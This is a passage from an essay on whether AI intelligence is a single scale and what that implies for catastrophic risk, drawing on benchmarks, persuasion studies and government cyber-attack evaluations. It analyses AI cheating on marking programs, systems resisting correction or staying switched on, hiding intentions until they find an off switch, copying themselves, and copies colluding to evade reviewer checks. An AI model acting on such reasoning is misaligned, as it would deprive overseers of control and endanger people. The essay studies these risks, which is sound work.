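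The surrounding software can matter even more. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software, which treats all developers' models alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. We can't say how good Astra is at these puzzles without specifying the set-up, which supports step 1. But we can judge the model and its software together as one system.

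A result can also depend on what counts as success. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring cheating. The same successful cheat counts as a success if the goal is to satisfy the program that marks the work, but as a failure if the goal is to do the work as intended.

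These examples support the claim that intelligence is relative to goals and environments, and they make it unlikely that any current model is best at everything. They are weaker evidence on whether models can be broadly compared. Systems that rank differently from task to task can still all be better than some other system at every task, as with Felten's center fielders.

### Strange intelligence

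Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that AI is "strange intelligence", with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike ours. A system may be superhuman in one area and worse than most people in another, or make a remarkable discovery and then a mistake no person would make. They give the example of an image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle. In their view, this mistake shows only that the classifier has blind spots, though it might show that the classifier was nowhere near our level if intelligence were a single quantity. Optical illusions show that people have blind spots too, and we don't usually take these as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

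They conclude from this that AI sceptics shouldn't infer from one absurd failure that a system lacks general intelligence, and that enthusiasts shouldn't infer from a high IQ score that it can do most of what people can. IQ tests may be a guide to people's broader abilities because those abilities rise together in humans, which needn't be true of machines.

Haznitrama and colleagues found direct evidence that AI models can struggle with a test for different reasons than people do. In one of their tests, the player searches boxes for a hidden token. After each find, the token moves to a box that hasn't held it yet, so the player has to remember where it has been. Eleven people scored an average of 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full record but had trouble using it. Several scored close to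 zero on the harder version when they saw the boxes as pictures. GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when it received written information along with the pictures.

For eight of the ten models, the versions of the tests that were hard had little or no relation to the ones people found hard, and some models tended to do worse on the versions people found easier. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose difficulties matched people's about as closely as people's matched one another's. Perhaps models' difficulties become more like people's as the models improve, but two models are weak evidence for this.

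In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They tried to measure models' full range of abilities against this standard, using a theory of human intelligence that places broad abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, beneath the general factor. The models of the time had very uneven abilities, doing well on knowledge but badly at storing long-term memories.

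This is compatible with a strong general factor. The factor comes from differences between systems, so it can't reveal a weakness they all share. If all six systems in the invented table had scored 5 on a memory test, the scores wouldn't vary, and the test would add nothing to the factor. A person who scored 80 would still have a far better memory than any of them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably continue to outperform machines at some things as long as the two differ in design. They think this mix of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely than a system that outperforms us at virtually all intellectual tasks. But we can't tell how good a system will be from the fact that its design differs from ours. Chess programs, for example, beat grandmasters without thinking like them.

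### From a general factor to a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main objection to a single scale is that any weighting of the abilities is arbitrary. Principal component analysis derives the weights from data, but the data depend on an arbitrary choice of tests and models.

How much the weights matter depends on which systems we compare. In the invented table, suppose maths has a weight of $w$ and writing a weight of $1-w$. System D then scores $90-20w$ and system F scores $70+20w$, so D wins if writing counts for more and F wins if maths does. But every system from 2025 beats every system from 2020 whatever the weights. So an arbitrary choice of weights decides the order only among close rivals. That may be why Hardy and colleagues found so much disagreement at the top of a leaderboard that was otherwise fairly consistent.

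A strong general factor therefore gives us a rough scale for comparing overall ability, at least for the systems and tests in the data. This makes it more useful than Kelly allows to describe one system as more capable overall. It also gives us some reason to expect progress in one area to come with progress in others, at least if developers carry on as they have. It doesn't show that any system is best at everything, or that the pattern will hold for new kinds of test. For instance, scores on Haznitrama and colleagues' picture puzzles had almost no correlation with the average of standard benchmarks, though the study tested only a few models.

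The factor also doesn't show how machines compare with people, because most of these studies include only machines. A model could have the highest general score and still be worse than a child at something no benchmark covers. Machines could also surpass us at nearly everything even if their scores had no general factor. To find out, researchers need to give people and machines the same tests, on tasks people care about, and compare the results task by task.

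## What follows for catastrophic risk

According to step 6 of the argument, catastrophe scenarios that rely on one omnipotent system fail. That is true of scenarios that require omnipotence, but a machine could threaten humanity without it. A burglar only has to open one lock while the owner is out, even if the owner is better at other things. Similarly, the machine would need an advantage over the people trying to stop it only in the activities that decided the outcome.

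Such a machine could be bad at many things that people care about. But outdoing individual people might not be enough, because its opponents would include companies, police forces and armies with their own computers, perhaps including other AI systems. Meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to defeat them.

### Two routes to catastrophe

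In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways AI might wipe out humanity. People might cause the disaster, either by accident or by using AI to make something like a deadly virus, or an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with ours and escape our control.

Step 6 has no bearing on misuse, because people supply the goal and much of the plan. Swoboda and colleagues cite an AI system built to find medicines. Researchers easily repurposed it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known ones. Someone would still have to make the chemicals, but the system did not need general intelligence to generate the candidates.

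The scenario in which AI escapes control requires more. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, people fail to specify what they really want, and the AI adopts subgoals that would help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on. It improves itself until it far surpasses us, and it resists when people try to correct it. Its superior planning, speed, memory and persuasion make it virtually impossible to stop, though none of these abilities has to be unlimited. The reconstruction also suggests that such a system might predict human behaviour very accurately, and the limits on foresight mainly affect this suggestion.

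Much popular scepticism about these scenarios has little to do with the nature of intelligence. Swoboda and colleagues examine three common arguments, about distraction, human frailty and checkpoints where people could intervene. The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and privacy violations. Its supporters say such talk increases hype and investment and lets technology executives dominate the debate.

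Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present harms. Even if the distraction argument showed that we should direct our attention elsewhere, the risk of extinction could still be as large as Bostrom fears.

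### Which activities need foresight

Research, persuasion, hacking and planning come up repeatedly in these scenarios. They differ in how far ahead a system has to predict.

| Activity | Foresight needed | What could slow a machine down |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Often little, because each result can guide the next attempt | Experiments, equipment and materials |
| Persuasion | Enough for one conversation | Getting access to people, and effects that fade |
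| Hacking | Enough for the next few steps | Defenders who notice, and networks it can't reach |
| Planning a takeover | Months or years, against opponents who react | All of the above, and bad luck |

Research in mathematics and software needs the least foresight, because a computer can check much of the work as soon as it is done. Genewein and colleagues list recent results from AI systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Another system found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them.

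Experiments limit how much faster thinking can speed up laboratory research. Suppose a project takes ten months, with eight months of thinking and programming and two of experiments. A machine that thinks and programs ten times as fast would finish in 2.8 months. Even an infinitely fast machine would need two months, so the project can't go more than five times as fast unless someone also speeds up the experiments. Even with that limit, the machine would finish far ahead of a rival who needs ten months.

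Planning depends on foresight the most. Because human affairs can be predicted only a short time ahead, a scheme that has to be worked out years in advance is less likely to work, though this matters less for a scheme that can adapt along the way.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated the proposal again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

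| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. No individual persuader in these experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

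In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' pace and length, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did.

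Speed is an advantage when time is limited, which is a problem for one of Davis's arguments against Bostrom. Davis wrote that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine can do whatever a faster one can if its user is willing to wait. That is true of a calculation with no deadline, but in a conversation, whoever can say more before it ends has an advantage.

Persuasion of this kind needs almost no foresight. The conversations on policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the AI could respond to each objection as it came up. But among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift.

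A fading effect matters less if the decision is immediate, such as a vote the next day. But the participants were volunteers talking to strangers about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI may not outperform persuaders whom people already know and trust, and that a persuasive AI may be unable to reach its intended audience. Shifting an opinion by a few points is also much easier than persuading a guard to open a door.

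### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In April 2026, it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which includes results from a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on this network takes 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish them.

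Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It finished an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts.

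A small gain in reliability could explain such a jump. If every step were equally likely to succeed and one failure ended the attack, a model would need to succeed at 96.3 percent of steps to complete three attempts in ten, and at 98.4 percent to complete six. In real attacks, steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry. The same arithmetic also supports the sceptics, because at 98.4 percent per step, a 320-step plan would succeed less than once in a hundred attempts.

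These networks were easy targets because they were small, the attacker already had access, nobody was defending them, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI has since tested models on a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time for GPT-6.2 Astra as 15.4 hours and the cost as $168. The successful models worked out a route themselves by forming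 hypotheses about the network, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools.

AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests. The network had automatic protection, but no security team to detect and respond to the attack. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

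Attacks like these need many steps but little long-range prediction, because the model observes the result of each step before choosing the next.

### Whether advantages combine

Sceptics can accept all these results and still doubt that systems with these abilities could cause a catastrophe. A system that breaks into networks and wins arguments may be unable to run a factory, and being good at each part of a plan doesn't guarantee being good at the whole. The network attacks are some evidence that models can combine abilities. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI report, describes The Last Ones and a simulated attack on an industrial control system as tests that require chaining different abilities over long sequences of actions. But those abilities all involve computers, so the tests don't show whether a model could combine hacking with persuasion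 and laboratory work against people who were trying to stop it.

Sceptics also point out that strong abilities haven't led to disaster so far. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions the observation that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's release caused no cyber catastrophe. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected a catastrophe straight away, but it is less reassuring about later models that can do things GPT-5.5 couldn't.

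Another objection is that a catastrophe would require many things to all go wrong. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply in *AI Risk Skepticism* that AI is already harmful and that even a harmless system is dangerous in the wrong hands. That doesn't answer the objection to a particular scenario, which is less likely than it sounds if every step has to work. For example, a plan with ten independent steps, each 90 percent likely to work, succeeds only about a third of the time.

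But a machine might get more than one chance to escape control. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and nobody notices the failures, 20 independent attempts have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If people notice the first failure and shut the system down, the chance remains 5 percent. Detection can therefore matter more than the quality of the plan, so the lack of human defenders in AISI's tests is an important gap.

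As a simple safeguard, Davis proposed putting an off switch inside the machine where it can't find or block it, connected to a small grenade if necessary. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a forum post, replies that the machine could behave well until it had found the switch, become too important to turn off, or built a copy without one. These plans are possible but not certain to work. Limited foresight would hurt the machine most if it had to wait for years, because it would have to expect that its owners wouldn't replace it or discover its intentions in the meantime.

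Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, agrees with Bostrom that we could probably do little about a superintelligence that had decided to exterminate us, but he denies that progress in AI is likely to produce one with that goal. Computers have done well at some tasks that people find difficult and badly at some that people find easy, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. Agar thinks machines will gradually acquire the ability to form goals and act on them, and that this gradual pace gives people ample protection.

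The Astra models are much less clumsy than Watson, at least inside a computer network, and they didn't need to learn to make coffee first. This weakens Agar's claim that the slow arrival of such abilities will protect us. But AISI chose the models' goal, so the result doesn't count against his view that machines are unlikely to want us extinct. Since Agar's case rests on what machines will want rather than what they can do, it doesn't depend on whether there can be a single superintelligence.

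### Davis on one-dimensional intelligence

Davis also objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity. He argued that without this simplification, important parts of Bostrom's case become much weaker, especially the expectation that machines will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. The forum post agrees that Bostrom should have discussed models with several dimensions, but points out that Bostrom doesn't believe in a single scale either. He wrote that if we learned an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do.

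Bostrom describes the growth of machine intelligence with a simple equation. The rate of improvement equals "optimization power", the skill and effort that go into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard the system is to improve. The forum post suggests giving each ability its own recalcitrance. We can write this as

$$\frac{dI_k}{dt} = \frac{O(I_1,\dots,I_n)}{R_k},$$

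where $I_k$ is the level of ability $k$, $R_k$ is its recalcitrance and $O$ is the optimization power that all the abilities produce together. The author still expects rapid growth unless there is a bottleneck.

The answer depends on how the abilities combine. Suppose a system improves itself by programming and by running experiments. Both abilities start at 1, but its ability to run experiments can't improve, and the recalcitrance of programming is 1. If optimization power is the average of the two abilities, programming still grows exponentially despite the fixed experimental ability, and reaches 296 after ten units of time. If optimization power is only as high as the weaker ability, the fixed ability prevents an explosion, and programming improves at a constant rate, reaching 11 in the same time.

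Davis is therefore right that a model with several dimensions can greatly weaken the case for rapid growth. But it doesn't have to, and nobody can tell from the number of dimensions whether AI research is more like the first case or the second. Even in the second case, the system becomes eleven times as good at programming, which could give it a large advantage in hacking.

### A gap without a single scale

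Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares answer the same objection in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence isn't one quantity. They also accept that more hardware may not always produce a smarter machine, that more intelligence may not always bring more power, and that abilities can hit bottlenecks and plateaus. But they see no reason for progress to stop close to the human level, since biological brains have limits that machines don't.

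Yudkowsky and Soares think machines could gain a lead over humans similar to the one humans have over chimpanzees. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and human intelligence has many limits, yet people have reached the Moon and chimpanzees are nowhere near doing so.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows that a gap can be decisive without a single scale of intelligence or a mind without limits. This refutes step 6 as a general rule, but it doesn't show how likely such a gap is. The people who reached the Moon worked with many others and relied on tools and knowledge built up over thousands of years. Chimpanzees also couldn't study the humans who were overtaking them, pass laws to slow them down or build rivals to compete with them. We can do all three, though we may not do them in time.

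### Many systems or one prevailing agent

A machine that has an advantage over people may not have one over other machines. Bostrom's worst scenarios involve a "singleton", a single decision-maker that nobody else can resist. His critics often reply that many AI systems will exist and will keep one another in check.

The forum post on Davis's paper describes a hypothetical company with a potion that makes its employees work ten times as fast. The author expects the company to take over the world unless the potion leaks or a rival buys some. Bostrom gives another reason why a leading system might keep growing. Large human organisations suffer from bureaucracy and employees whose interests differ from their employer's, whereas the parts of an AI system needn't have conflicting preferences.

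The evidence on whether one system could stay ahead is mixed. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, but its lead on that test was short, as AISI reported within weeks that GPT-5.5 had matched its original success rate. On Zero Energy, however, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, although both came from the same company. A lead of one generation can therefore decide a contest even if rivals catch up soon after.

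Falling costs should also give more people access to AI abilities. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of running a given AI workload continued to fall fourfold each year, a workload that now takes $1 billion of computing would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Wider access would make it harder for one agent to prevail using today's strongest abilities alone, but easier for a small group to misuse them. Genewein and colleagues expect attackers and defenders in fields such as cybersecurity to use far more AI, so the most expensive systems might still have the advantage there.

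Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a detailed alternative to the singleton. He expects AI to develop as a wide range of services that each perform certain tasks for people. One of these would develop new services. Together, they could eventually do everything a superintelligent agent could, without any one system having a broad goal of its own. Drexler denies that a collection of agents is equivalent to a single agent, and he thinks competition would allow systems to check one another's work.

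Drexler warns that even in this future, the services could empower bad actors and make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent. He also says researchers need to study how to prevent a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

Genewein and colleagues treat large groups of agents as one possible route to superintelligence, alongside bigger models, new methods and AI that improves AI. A superintelligence reached this way would be made up of many systems, so having many systems doesn't rule out having a superintelligence. Whether the group is dangerous depends on what its members do together.

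### When systems check one another

Drexler argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt under the right conditions. One condition is whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI proposes a harmful plan and three others review it, each of which misses one harmful plan in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a harmful plan one time in a thousand. If they are identical copies that see the same information and make the same mistakes, all three will miss it one time in ten, so the second and third reviewers add nothing.

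Most cases lie between these extremes. If a share $s$ of harmful plans fools every reviewer, and each of $n$ reviewers independently misses a share $p$ of the rest, the share that gets through is

$$s + (1-s)\,p^{\,n}.$$

If $s$ is 5 percent, adding reviewers cannot reduce the chance that they all miss a problem below 5 percent. Reviewers from different developers, with different training, might share fewer blind spots. But the similar pattern of scores across models suggests that they may still have learned from much of the same material.

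Copies may also cooperate on purpose. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one model, and 600 of them find a way to message one another and attack another company's computers. Having so many copies doesn't prevent the attack, and it adds participants. The other 400 stay out of it, but they protect the victim only if they notice the attack and either stop it or warn somebody.

Separate systems are more likely to check one another if they have different goals, can see what the others are doing and gain something by reporting or stopping them. They also need comparable abilities, because a weak monitor may not understand what a stronger system is doing. Even systems that check one another may not protect us. Rival property developers sue and outbid one another and report one another to the planning office, but not to protect the squirrels whose woods they are clearing. Competition between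 AI systems would protect us only if some of the strong ones were working on our behalf, or if the others would lose something by harming us.
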